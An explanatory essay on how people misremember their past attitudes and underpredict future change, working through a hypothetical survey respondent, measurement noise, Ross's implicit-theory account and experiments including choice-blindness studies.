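# Rewriting memories of past attitudes and the end-of-history illusion

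## Four measurements of a person's change of mind

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a policy or a person. Values are the general principles and goals that someone considers important. Both change over a lifetime, and psychologists suspect that people misjudge how much. People seem to remember their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than the answers they gave at the time show. Psychologists call this error consistency bias. People also seem to expect little further change in themselves, while acknowledging that they have already changed a good deal. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson named this expectation in *The End of History Illusion* (2013).

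Testing either claim means comparing answers that people give at different times or about different times. It is easy to compare the wrong answers, so a made-up example helps to distinguish them.

Marta is 30 when she fills in a survey about a plan to charge drivers for entering the city centre. The scale runs from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and she circles 3. Ten years later she takes the same survey and circles 6. Without showing her the old form, the interviewer asks what she answered ten years ago, and she says 5. He then asks what she will answer ten years from now, and she says 6.

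That makes four answers:

- **A1**, the earlier answer as recorded: 3
- **A2**, the present answer: 6
- **R**, the earlier answer as she now recalls it: 5
- **P**, the future answer as she now predicts it: 6

A1 is a contemporaneous record, meaning an answer someone wrote down while holding the attitude. R is about the same moment in Marta's life, but she gives it ten years later, in the same sitting as A2 and P.

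The four measurements give three kinds of change. Actual change is A2 − A1, which for Marta is 3 points. Remembered change is A2 − R, which is 1 point. Predicted change is P − A2, which is zero. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, define the three in the same way, except that their predictions and recollections cover the same interval. Marta's prediction is about her forties and her recollection is about her thirties, so her predicted change of zero does not contradict her actual change of 3 points, because she may have settled down.

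### What Marta can work out for herself

If nobody had kept the form, Marta could still judge whether she had changed her mind about the charge by comparing her present view (A2) with the view she remembers (R). This method, introspective comparison, gives only A2 − R and doesn't use A1.

The three points of actual change split into two parts:

A2 − A1 = (A2 − R) + (R − A1)

For Marta, that is 3 = 1 + 2. She can find the remembered change of 1 by thinking about it, but she would need the old form to discover the 2-point error in her recollection. If she had recalled a 6, she would have reported no change, as would a neighbour who circled 6 both times and remembered it perfectly. Marta and the neighbour would then presumably both feel that they had always held this opinion.

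Recollection can also exaggerate a change. If Marta recalled a 1, she would believe that she had moved five points when she had moved only three. R does not have to fall between A1 and A2, so only evidence can show whether it does.

### Why the old answer is hard to get back

All this is puzzling on an old and natural picture of memory, which *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* calls the "xerox model", where remembering an opinion means producing a duplicate of it. The picture goes back to Plato, who compared memory to a block of wax that takes the impression of a seal ring, so people either still have the impression or have lost it. Hume also thought that memory preserves the original form of an experience and that any departure from that form comes from a defect in memory. If memory worked like this, Marta would either recall her 3 or recall nothing.

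Most psychologists now think memory is constructive rather than reproductive. In *The seven sins of memory*, Schacter (2022) explains that people build a recollection when they need it, partly from what they stored and partly from what they know, believe and feel at that moment. He sorts the resulting errors into seven kinds and uses "bias" for distortions of the past that come from present knowledge, beliefs and feelings. Consistency bias is a common form.

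Marta might rebuild her past attitude like this. She almost certainly never stored the number 3, but she may remember that she drove to work in those days, that a colleague kept talking about the charge at lunch, and that she found both sides tiresome. To get from these memories to a rating, she has to ask what a person like her would have thought, and the person she knows best is her present self, who is in favour. She will also rely, without putting it into words, on some belief about whether opinions of this kind usually change, which psychologists call an implicit theory. She arrives at a 5, which feels like a memory and is partly based on one.

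A reconstructed memory can still be accurate. *Defending the narrative self*, a philosophical defence of the stories people tell about their own lives, accepts that these stories are selective, interpretive and reconstructive, but denies that they must therefore be false. That seems right, within limits. If Marta remembers writing an angry letter to the council about the charge, she can infer that her rating was low and may be very close to the truth. Schacter regards memory errors as by-products of processes useful in everyday life. Reconstruction is a problem specifically for attitudes that left few traces, such as a mild opinion about a road charge.

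To notice that she has changed, then, Marta needs evidence of her earlier view that her later views have not affected, such as a diary or the account of a friend with a good memory. Without it, she compares her present view with a memory that may have changed along with it. Slow changes are even harder to notice. Someone who moves from 3 to 6 over ten years may never have a week when the new view clashed with the old one, so she has no moment of changing her mind to remember. A change that a person has neither noticed nor chosen is a drift. A drift can be an improvement, and Marta at 40 may well have the better opinion about road charges.

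### Size and direction

Marta's brother Tomas took part in the same survey. He circled 5 at the first date and 2 at the second. He remembers circling 4 the first time and expects to circle 3 in ten years. His changes are both positive and negative, and the sign matters when averaging them.

| | Actual change | Remembered change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Tomas | −3 | −2 | +1 |
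| Average with signs kept | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average with signs dropped | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Directional change includes the sign, while absolute change measures only the size. The two people's directional changes over ten years average zero because they changed by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their absolute changes average 3 points, and on average they remember half that much change and expect a sixth as much in the future.

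Both averages are correct. A polling firm would use the directional average to find out whether the city has come to support the charge more, and someone studying whether people stay the same would use the absolute average. Molouki and colleagues compute both because a rise in a trait or value often counts as an improvement and a fall as a decline, and absolute change doesn't show whether a person has grown kinder or colder.

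Keeping or dropping the signs can reverse a conclusion. In the table, Marta and Tomas together expect too much change if one keeps the signs (+0.5 against an actual 0) and too little if one drops them (0.5 against 3). This comparison is a shortcut because it sets predictions for the coming decade against actual change in the last one, but the same reversal could happen with predictions and outcomes for a single decade.

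### Change that is only noise

Dropping the sign causes a problem for nearly every study of how much people change. People asked the same question on Monday and again on Thursday will often give different answers even though their attitude hasn't changed. They may have been tired, or the previous question may have made them think of traffic jams, or they may have been hovering between 3 and 4 and had to circle one. This variation is called measurement error. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York lecture, points out that *error* here comes from a Latin root meaning "to wander" and does not mean a mistake. Its example is a medical student who blew twenty times into a device that measures the speed of the breath and got readings from 645 to 695 litres a minute, though his lungs had not changed.

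To work out the size of the effect, suppose that a person's true attitude stays the same and that each answer equals that attitude plus a random error. The errors on the two occasions are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s.

1. When the two answers are subtracted, the true attitude cancels. What remains is the difference between the two errors.
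2. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two variances, 2s², so its standard deviation is s√2, or about 1.41s.
3. The average size of a normal quantity with mean zero, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
4. Multiplying gives s√2 × √(2/π) = 2s/√π, or about 1.13s.

Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*, give the average distance between two independent draws from a normal distribution as about 1.13 standard deviations. So people whose attitudes have not changed will show an average absolute change of about 1.13 times the standard deviation of the error. Their directional changes average zero because upward and downward errors cancel, but absolute changes cannot cancel because none are negative.

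*We need to talk about reliability*, a guide for researchers who measure the same people twice, estimates s by multiplying the standard deviation of everybody's answers by √(1 − reliability), where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. For illustration, suppose answers about the charge have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale and a reliability of 0.7. Then s is about 0.82, and the average absolute change will be about 0.93 points even if nobody's attitude has changed.

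Noise is a poor explanation of Marta's three-point change. With these figures, about one unchanged person in a hundred would give two answers that far apart, though that would still be about ten in a survey of a thousand such people. Noise also inflates large changes less than small ones. A true change of one point would show up as an average absolute change of about 1.25, and a true change of three points as almost exactly 3. These figures are idealized, since people circle whole numbers and someone whose true attitude is 7 can only err downward, but the rough sizes should hold.

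A larger survey does not remove the problem if a researcher averages each person's absolute difference on each question. It only makes the estimate of the 1.13s more precise. Survey researchers have a partial check on whether a change is real. The analysis in *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* starts from the idea that a real change in one attitude should come with changes in closely related attitudes, while error would affect related and unrelated items alike. If Marta has really come to support the charge, her views on bus lanes and parking fees have probably changed too.

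The noise is also unlikely to be equal across the three differences, which seems the more serious difficulty. Marta gave A1 and A2 ten years apart, in different moods, so their errors are probably independent. She gave A2 and R within a minute of each other, so a generous mood that afternoon would have raised both numbers and cancelled out of the difference. The standard deviation of a difference is s√(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation between the two measurements. Schneider (2014) works through this formula for a pair of ability tests in *Difference scores, the absolute deviation, and the half-normal distribution*. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the average size of the difference due to noise is 0.80s, compared with 1.13s if they are independent. Remembered change can thus come out smaller than actual change even for people who recall their old attitudes perfectly.

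### Two questions

With the four answers in hand, the two claims at the start of the section become questions that someone could settle.

**Does R slide toward A2?** Marta's did, by two points out of three, but a single case like hers cannot show why. If she had forgotten everything and picked 4 because it is the middle of the scale, R would also have been closer to A2 than A1 is, without any influence from her present opinion. People who started in the middle make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. Someone who went from 4 to 7 will be exactly right if they guess the midpoint, but will say 5 or 6 if their present view influences the recollection. Answering the question therefore requires A1, and preferably also a group of people whose attitudes did not change, to show what ordinary forgetting looks like.

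**Is P − A2 too small?** P − A2 can be small even when a person expects to change a lot. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a blog about psychological statistics, uses an example to explain this point, which comes from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. A person scores 50 out of 100 on extraversion and expects to move by 15 points over ten years, but has no idea in which direction. The best single guess is the average of 35 and 65, which is 50, so the predicted change is zero. Marta may likewise have answered 6 because she thinks she will end up at 5 or 7 and can't tell which. Her P − A2 would then be a fair forecast of her directional change but a bad forecast of her absolute change.

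We can check P directly by waiting ten years and asking Marta again, but noise in her new answer will make her look changed even if she is not. A quicker check is to ask people ten years older than Marta how much they have changed since they were her age. Their answers are remembered changes, so any error that affects R affects them too. If people do remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, older people will report too little change, and a forecast that roughly matches their reports may still be too small.

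## How beliefs about stability shape memories of past attitudes

The best-known explanation of how someone like Marta arrives at a 5 comes from Michael Ross, a social psychologist who published it in 1989. Grabowski and Broemer (2015), in *Temporal Self-Extension*, restate his account as two steps:

1. The person assesses where they stand now on the attribute they are trying to recall.
2. The person consults a naive theory of that attribute to guess whether they stood somewhere else at the earlier date.

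These unspoken beliefs are theories only in a loose sense. Ross thought that they cover how consistent an attribute naturally is and some principles about what makes it change. Marta may believe that her political opinions hardly change, that her taste in music has changed a good deal, and that having children changes both. If she spelled out her reasoning, it would be roughly that nothing happened between 30 and 40 to change her mind about traffic, so she must have thought much the same at 30 as she does now.

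These two steps need not make the remembered past resemble the present. Grabowski and Broemer point out that the size of the distortion depends on how accurate a person's beliefs about change are. Someone with the right beliefs could reconstruct an old attitude perfectly without remembering it. Consistency bias arises when a person's attitude has changed but they believe it has stayed the same.

People can also compare the two periods carefully. Schwarz, Wänke and Bless (1993), in *Subjective assessments and evaluations of change*, contrast this with quicker shortcuts, which include theories of stability and change. A careful comparison takes motivation, spare mental capacity and relevant information, and people who lack any of these tend to fall back on a shortcut. Marta, answering a stranger's questions in her hallway, probably lacks all three. A politician preparing for a hostile interview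 about her old views on the charge would presumably read her old speeches.

### Why people expect their attitudes to stay the same

Some beliefs about change are widely shared, such as that people mellow with age or that the young are radical. People presumably learn other beliefs about change from those around them. Leith, Ward and colleagues (2014) note in *Changing theories of change* that feedback from parents and teachers can affect whether someone believes that intelligence and personality can change, and that experimenters can also alter this belief.

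Personal experience is a less reliable guide to how much opinions change than one might expect. People who reconstruct their old opinions by assuming stability will remember their opinions as long-standing, and will take those memories as confirmation that their opinions are stable.

Over weeks or months, it is sensible to assume that an attitude is stable. In *Attitude Strength, Attitude Stability, and the Effects of Analyzing Reasons*, Erber, Hodges and Wilson collect definitions in which psychologists describe attitudes as enduring almost by nature, and they cite supporting evidence. For example, the political attitudes of civil rights workers changed little over twenty years. Those workers were committed to a cause, so they are a poor guide to how firmly people hold views on something like road charges, but even mild opinions don't usually reverse in a month.

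Suppose 90 people out of 100 have kept the same opinion since the spring. If all 100 assume that they thought the same then as they do now, 90 will be right, and the assumption is probably more accurate than relying on a faint memory. But it is wrong for all ten who changed their minds, so it can't detect changes of opinion.

The assumption that attitudes are stable weakens over decades, and for some attitudes people expect change from the start, as parents do when they believe they have grown more conservative with age. In Ross's second step, people then adjust their recollection away from their present attitude.

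### A formula for the reconstruction

Ross explained his account in words. The following formula is a simplified restatement, and he did not propose it:

R = w·m + (1 − w)(A2 − T)

Here R and A2 are the recalled and present answers, as before. The other letters stand for:

- **m**, whatever survives in memory of the earlier answer, expressed as a rating
- **w**, the weight that the person gives to that memory, from 0 to 1
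- **T**, the change that the person's implicit theory leads them to expect between the earlier date and now, with its sign

A2 − T is the answer the person would give by inference alone. If w is 1, they report the surviving memory, as in the "xerox model". If w is 0, they remember nothing and answer A2 − T.

For Marta, A1 = 3 and A2 = 6. Assume that the trace left in her memory is accurate, so m = 3, but that it is faint, so w = 0.2. If she believes that her opinions don't change, T = 0 and

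R = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4

She remembers a change of 0.6 points, when she really changed by 3. Now suppose that she believes she has become much more enthusiastic about this sort of policy, by about 4 points. Then

R = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (6 − 4) = 2.2

This time she remembers a change of 3.8 points, more than actually occurred. Her memory and the way she uses it are the same in both cases.

A little algebra shows why. When the surviving memory is accurate (m = A1), the formula becomes

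A2 − R = w(A2 − A1) + (1 − w)T

Remembered change is a weighted average of the real change and the change the person expected, T. When the weight on the real change is w = 0.2, the expectation counts four times as much. People underestimate their change when T is smaller than the real change and overestimate it when T is larger. If Marta expected a change of 3 points, she would correctly remember her 3-point change, but mostly because her expectation happened to be right.

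Marta's neighbour, who circled 6 both times, can misremember too. If he believes he has moved 4 points toward the charge, he will recall a 2.8 and remember a change of 3.2 points that never happened. If he believes his attitude has stayed the same, he will correctly recall a 6.

The formula does not account for people who guess the middle of the scale, or for the possibility that present views alter the memory m itself as well as the inference from A2. It is still adequate for comparing Ross's account with competing accounts.

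### Other explanations of the same error

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory assumes less than Ross's. Bem argued that people often learn their own attitudes as an onlooker would, by observing what they do and in what circumstances. Someone who notices that she always takes the bus, though she owns a car, may conclude that she likes the bus. If Marta works out her attitudes this way, then when the interviewer asks about the past, she will rely on the available evidence, which is mostly about the present, and give much the same answer as she gives about her current attitude. In the formula, w is close to 0 and T is always 0. If Bem is right, the error should be largest for mild attitudes, where people have few inner cues, and it should occur even in people who feel no discomfort about changing their minds. Bem can't easily explain a recollection that exaggerates a change, unless the person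 can see present evidence of having changed.

Anthony Greenwald thought the error had a function. In *The Totalitarian Ego* (1980), he describes the self as a personal historian who revises the record, and compares this to the rewriting of newspapers in Orwell's *1984*. He identifies three biases. People remember the past as if they had been at the centre of it, they take credit for successes more readily than for failures, and they resist changes to what they already know. He calls the third bias cognitive conservatism and includes the rewriting of memory in it.

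Greenwald treats rewriting memories of past attitudes as a form of resistance to change, which seems odd because someone who has adopted a new opinion has not resisted change. He argues that rewriting lets people take in new information without noticing that anything has changed, so they can learn from their mistakes and still feel they were right all along. He compares them to politicians who declare that they always supported a previously unpopular policy that has just proven wise. He also compares the self to totalitarianism, but admits that the comparison fails in some respects, since the self has no counterpart to terror.

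Greenwald and Ross seem to disagree most about important attitudes. Greenwald argued that all three biases grow stronger when something matters to the person, although he had little evidence about memory in particular and listed that question among those nobody had studied. The formula implies the opposite, because an attitude that matters to someone probably leaves more traces, so w should be higher and the error smaller. People would also be more motivated to make the careful comparison that Schwarz and colleagues describe. A study could help decide between the two views by asking people to recall important and unimportant attitudes that had been recorded at the time and had since changed by similar amounts.

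Another possible explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to look consistent. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), conflicting thoughts make people uncomfortable, and someone might relieve that discomfort by misremembering the old opinion. More simply, Marta may remember her 3 but say 5 because she doesn't want the interviewer to think her fickle. If so, the error should shrink when she answers anonymously or among people who admire a change of mind. Ross would expect little improvement in either case, because on his account she is already giving her best guess.

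### Running down the past self

A wish to look good can also make people remember their past selves as more different from their present selves than they were. Greenwald noticed this in 1980, when he compared people who see improvement in themselves where none has occurred to companies that sell a "new, improved" product after changing little but the packaging. Anne Wilson and Ross developed the idea into temporal self-appraisal theory. They proposed that people protect a favourable view of themselves by disparaging their distant past selves and complimenting their recent ones, and they tested this in six studies in *From chump to champ* (2001).

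Participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present selves, even when ratings made at the time showed no improvement. They also saw more improvement in themselves than in acquaintances and siblings over the same period. If they were merely applying a general theory that people improve with age, they should have credited their siblings with just as much improvement.

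Wilson argues in *How do people's perceptions of their former selves affect their current self-appraisals?* that distance matters because people feel that a recent self is part of who they are and a distant one is separate. In one experiment, she selected people who reported little social success in the past and varied how far away that past felt. Those for whom it felt distant rated their present social success more favourably. How distant a former self feels corresponds only loosely to how much time has passed. In *Autobiographical Memory and Conceptions of Self*, participants praised or criticized the same former self depending on how far away it felt.

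Researchers disagree about whether a motive is at work. Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) think so, because the effects they observed in memories of moral conduct held for people's own past actions but not for other people's. Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a wish to feel good. They assume that good qualities are common, while bad qualities are rarer but more varied, and that people tend to keep their good qualities over time because these get reinforced. Any quality that a past self has and the present self lacks is therefore likely to be bad. A man who asks himself how he differs from his 15-year-old self will think of his sulking and his unpaid debts, but not his sense of humour, because he still has it. In six experiments with 1,796 participants in total, they confirmed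 the model's predictions and found no evidence of motivated self-perception across time.

Their model explains why distant selves look worse, but it is less clear why it would make siblings look different from oneself, so the motive is probably still part of the explanation. For attitudes, temporal self-appraisal applies more narrowly than Ross's original account, only where the person sees one end of the scale as better. A man who once held opinions about immigrants that now embarrass him could flatter himself by exaggerating how far he has come, or by forgetting that he ever held them. Most people have no such reason to misremember what they once thought about road charges.

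### Romanians remembering life under Communism

These explanations leave open what happens when society changes along with the person. Ross acknowledged that people apply their theories only under certain conditions, but he did not explore those conditions. Cuc and Hirst (2000), in *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, explored them in Romania, where the Communist government had fallen in December 1989 and market prices had later replaced those set by the state. They studied Romanians' memories of their earlier political opinions and of the earlier prices of common and uncommon products to learn whether a theory that people use when past and present circumstances are alike still applies when circumstances have changed.

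People's recollections of prices were sensitive to the new political and economic environment, but their recollections of political opinions were not. Even a revolution does not seem to have made people infer that they must have seen politics differently before it. Perhaps people think of a price as a fact about the economy and of an opinion as a fact about themselves, so that only the price has to change when the economy does. In the formula, T depends on what kind of thing the person is recalling, and a drastic change of circumstances does not automatically raise it.

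The result could also mean that many Romanians held much the same political opinions in private before and after 1989, and changed only in what they dared to express. If so, their theory that their attitudes were stable was correct, and their memories may have been too. Settling this would require a record from the time of what people privately thought, and answers given to officials in a dictatorship are unlikely to provide one. A lack of sensitivity is also harder to establish than sensitivity, because a study may miss sensitivity if it is too small or its questions are too coarse.

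### Which theory applies when

Ross's account does not fully address the fact that people hold many theories at once, and the Romanian study only begins to fill this gap. Marta may believe that her politics are steady, that people mind charges less as they earn more, and that everybody has come to like cars less over the last ten years. T could be 0, 1 or 4 depending on which of these beliefs occurs to her, and the old opinion she recalls will be too high or too low accordingly.

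The wording of the question may be enough to change Marta's answer. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment in which first-year students reported a good or a bad event from two years earlier and then rated their satisfaction with life. Students who recalled a good event were more satisfied. The pattern reversed among other students, whom the experimenters reminded that two years ago was before they entered university, apparently because these students treated the event as part of a finished period and compared the present with it. The students were rating their present lives, so the experiment bears on recalled attitudes only by analogy. But an interviewer who asks Marta what she thought "before you had children" may well get a different answer from one who asks what she thought ten years ago.

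People's goals also influence which theory they hold. Across seven studies, Leith and colleagues found that people who had received threatening feedback or remembered a failure more strongly endorsed the view that characteristics can change. People also took this view of a favoured politician's past gaffes, but leaned toward the view that character is fixed when the gaffes were an opponent's. This makes Ross's account harder to separate from the motivational ones. Marta might reconstruct her old opinion just as Ross described, but use whichever theory gives the more flattering result.

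Researchers can choose the theory so freely that they can make the account fit any recollection after the fact. Marta's 5 follows from the formula if w = 0.2 and she expected a change of half a point, but also if w = 1/3 and she expected no change. Inferring from the 5 that she must believe in near-perfect stability doesn't test the account, because the inference rests only on the recollection it is supposed to explain. To test the account, researchers have to find out T independently, by asking people about their theories separately or by giving them one.

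In *How pleasant was your childhood?*, Winkielman and Schwarz (2001) planted a belief about memory rather than about change. Participants recalled either four childhood events, which felt easy, or twelve, which felt difficult. The experimenters then led them to believe either that unpleasant periods of life fade from memory or that pleasant ones do. Among people who had struggled to recall twelve events, those who believed that unpleasant periods fade rated their childhoods as less happy than those who believed that pleasant periods fade, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that they had a lot of unpleasantness to forget. Among people who had found recall easy, those who believed that unpleasant periods fade gave the happier ratings. A belief acquired minutes earlier had changed how people judged years of their own lives. There was no record of how happy the childhoods had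 been, so the experiment could not show which group's ratings were more accurate.

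## Laboratory studies that change an attitude and then ask for the old one

Winkielman and Schwarz changed how people judged their childhoods, but they had no records from the time to check those judgments against. Psychologists studying attitudes can avoid this problem by recording an attitude before deliberately changing it.

The experimenter asks people what they think about some issue and records their answers (A1). A week or more later, a randomly chosen part of the group hears an argument or does something else meant to change their minds. Then everyone states their present view (A2) and tries to reproduce their original answer (R).

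The control group matters as much as the old answers. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, ordinary forgetting, guessing and measurement error should affect both about equally. If the treated group's recollections are less accurate than the control group's, and the errors lean toward their new view, the treatment caused the extra error.

### An essay, a discussion and a text

Bem and McConnell (1970) ran an early experiment to defend Bem's self-perception theory. Psychologists already knew that people who write an essay against their own opinion often move somewhat toward the position they argued. Festinger's followers attributed this to the discomfort of contradicting oneself. Bem doubted that people still had the old opinion in mind, and so doubted that they felt any contradiction. He and McConnell recorded students' views on how much control students should have over the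 courses a university offers. About a week later, the students wrote essays against those views. When the experimenters asked for the original answers, the students gave their new attitudes, believing they had held them all along.

This started a dispute about what happens when an experimenter reminds people of their first answer. Greenwald (1975) explains that dissonance theory predicts people should change more, because the reminder makes the contradiction more obvious. Bem's theory predicts they should change less, because the reminder gives them a clear inner cue and so less need to infer their attitude from the essay. Greenwald concluded that experiments of this type could not settle the matter. The memory failure doesn't depend on which theory is right, because it concerns what people recall after changing, not why they changed.

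Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students about a list of social issues, including busing, the policy of driving children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. According to *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, a blog post about the experiment, the students came back a couple of weeks later. The experimenters put them into small discussion groups whose members all took the same side on busing. Each group also included a confederate, a student working for the experimenters, who had prepared good arguments for the other side and was very persuasive.

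The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers and said they would check them against the old forms. Students in the control group, who had not been through a discussion, recalled their answers accurately. Among students who had been through one, those who had started out against busing remembered being much more favourable to it than they had been, and those who had started out in favour remembered, on average, having been against it.

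Students who had forgotten their original attitudes and guessed the middle of the scale could not have produced that last result, because their guesses would not, on average, fall on the opposite side from their original position.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, give the fullest figures. They studied beliefs (judgments that something is true), whereas the older experiments studied attitudes. Psychology students rated the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited back only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. In the first experiment, 128 students returned 7 to 11 weeks later. Each was randomly assigned to read a text of nearly 2,000 words that presented the research as either supporting or contradicting their own belief.

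Afterwards the students rated the claim again. The experimenter took that sheet away and gave them another, on which they had to circle their answer from the start of the semester. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 117 students, who read on paper and could take notes.

Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings so they could average believers and disbelievers together. A rating of 1 then meant the firmest form of a student's initial view, and higher ratings were closer to the opposite view.

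| | First answer | After reading | Recalled first answer | Actual change | Remembered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read the opposing text moved by almost two points and remembered moving by less than half a point.

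In the rows for the agreeing text, students became less sure even though they had read that they were right, probably because of measurement error. Wolfe and Williams had picked people with extreme first answers, and some of those answers were more extreme than the person's usual view. These people's next answers would move back toward the middle whatever they read. The same effect would make their recollections look too moderate.

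The agreeing-text rows are a rough guide to what happens without persuasion, so one can subtract them from the opposing-text rows. In the first experiment, the opposing text produced an extra 1.37 points of change and an extra 0.93 points of error in recollection. In the second, the figures were 1.42 and 0.88. The students therefore missed roughly two-thirds of the change the text caused. If they assumed that their beliefs had been stable, the reconstruction formula puts the weight on the surviving memory at about a third. The subtraction is imperfect because the agreeing text may have strengthened some beliefs, and no group read about an unrelated topic.

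How well students understood the text's case against their belief did not predict how accurately they recalled their first answers, whether understanding was measured by recognizing sentences from the text or by listing its evidence.

Wolfe and Williams also used a statistical test called mediation analysis to check whether the text distorted recollection by changing belief, and found that nearly all of the effect came through the change in belief. This result deserves less weight than the averages because they calculated both the change in belief and the error in recollection by subtracting from the same first answer. A careless first answer would inflate both and make them look connected.

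A changed attitude can also alter what people remember doing. Ross, McFarland and Fletcher (1981) exposed students to a message either for or against frequent toothbrushing, then asked them, in what looked like a separate study, how often they had brushed their teeth over the past two weeks. Students who had heard the case against brushing reported brushing less often. There was no record of how often the students had actually brushed, so the experiment cannot show which group was more accurate. But the students were assigned to the messages at random and heard them after the two weeks in question, so the two groups had presumably brushed about equally often, and at least one group's reports must have been inaccurate.

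This matters for anyone who tries to detect a change of mind by recalling what they did. Marta may think that she can't remember her old opinion of the road charge but can remember how often she drove into town. If her current opinion has altered that memory too, the memory will match it, and the match will be little evidence that her opinion has stayed the same.

### People who remember too much change

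If Ross is right that people apply a theory of change, they should make the opposite mistake about things they expect to change. Conway and Ross (1984) tested this with a study skills course in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*. Students who wanted to take the course first rated their own skills. The experimenters then randomly assigned half of them to the course and half to a waiting list.

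The course did not raise the students' grades. When it ended, the experimenters asked everyone to recall their first ratings as accurately as they could. Those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no systematic error. The students who took the course thus reported improvement by understating their original ratings. They also expected better grades than the waiting-list students did, and later remembered their grades for that term as better than they were.

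The theory of change explains this result, but so does the wish to have spent one's time well. The paper's title suggests the second explanation. A student who has sat through a useless course has a reason to think it helped that a student on a waiting list lacks. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the people who expected to improve were the same people who had put in the effort.

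A study of menstrual symptoms comes closer to isolating the effect of expectation. McFarland, Ross and DeCourville (1989) had women fill in daily questionnaires and asked for their theories of how menstruation affects them. Later, some of the women recalled how they had felt during their last period, and others how they had felt between periods.

In the daily answers, physical symptoms varied over the cycle but moods did not. The more a woman believed in menstrual distress, the more she exaggerated her symptoms when recalling her last period. The belief made no difference among women who recalled the days between periods, so a general tendency to remember feeling bad would not explain the pattern.

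The study is valuable because the researchers measured the theory separately, as a proper test of Ross's account requires. But they did not assign the theories at random, so women with strong beliefs may have differed in other ways. Comparing each woman's recollection with her own daily answers removes one concern, that the believers simply had worse periods.

The same overstatement may have misled researchers. In Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), people who read evidence on both sides of a controversial issue said that their views had become more extreme, an effect called attitude polarization. Wolfe and Williams point out that this effect shows up most often when researchers ask people whether their views have changed, and that ratings taken before and after mostly don't show it. People may feel that reading the evidence must have strengthened their convictions.

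### Choice blindness

In all of these studies, the experimenters kept participants' old answers unaltered and did not show them to the participants. A group at Lund University in Sweden instead altered the answers and handed them back.

In the first study to use this method, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which one they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then presented the rejected face as the chosen one and asked why they had chosen it. Many people did not notice the switch and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. The explanations are a form of confabulation, a sincere account of something that never happened.

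*Lifting The Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) extended the method to moral opinions. According to Corbyn's *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, 160 volunteers filled in a paper questionnaire, rating their agreement with 12 statements, either about general moral principles or about issues in the news. When a volunteer turned over the first page, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements underneath that meant the opposite. The volunteer's pen marks stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

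The experimenter then asked the volunteers to read some statements aloud, including two of the reversed ones, and explain their ratings. Of the volunteers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one statement.

How often people notice such changes depends a good deal on the set-up. In a related experiment during Sweden's 2010 election campaign, the Lund researchers altered people's answers to a policy survey, and participants spotted no more than 22% of the changes.

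*Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports that the effect remains when experimenters take attention, engagement with the task and social pressure into account. This suggests that people really failed to notice the swap, rather than being too polite to accuse a researcher of tampering. The Lund group also found no difference in meaning or emotion between what people said about genuine choices and what they said about swapped ones. That gives some further support, since someone covering for an awkward moment would presumably sound more hesitant.

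#### Effects a week later

In those experiments, the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they could not tell whether it had a lasting effect. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before revealing it.

They worked with 140 people recruited on the Lund campus and used a tablet in place of the trick clipboard. Each participant marked on a line from 0% to 100% how far they agreed with 12 proposals about health care, education and the environment, such as putting the state back in charge of elementary schools. The experimenter then returned and went over four of the answers. The software had moved two of these across the middle of the line, to a random point between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%.

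All participants had to read out the proposal and say where they stood on it, and half also had to explain why. Anyone could press a button and mark a new answer, and the experimenter told participants so if they hesitated. Participants corrected only half of the altered answers.

Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later on paper, and once more about a week after the first session. In both groups, attitudes had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was still there after a week. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment, with 232 participants, produced the same results. People who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

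Participants in both groups saw the same kind of false answer, but those who argued for it moved further. They had made a case for the new position themselves, and they trusted their own reasoning. Strandberg's later dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, draws together studies run close to real elections and also concludes that this sort of reasoning plays an important part.

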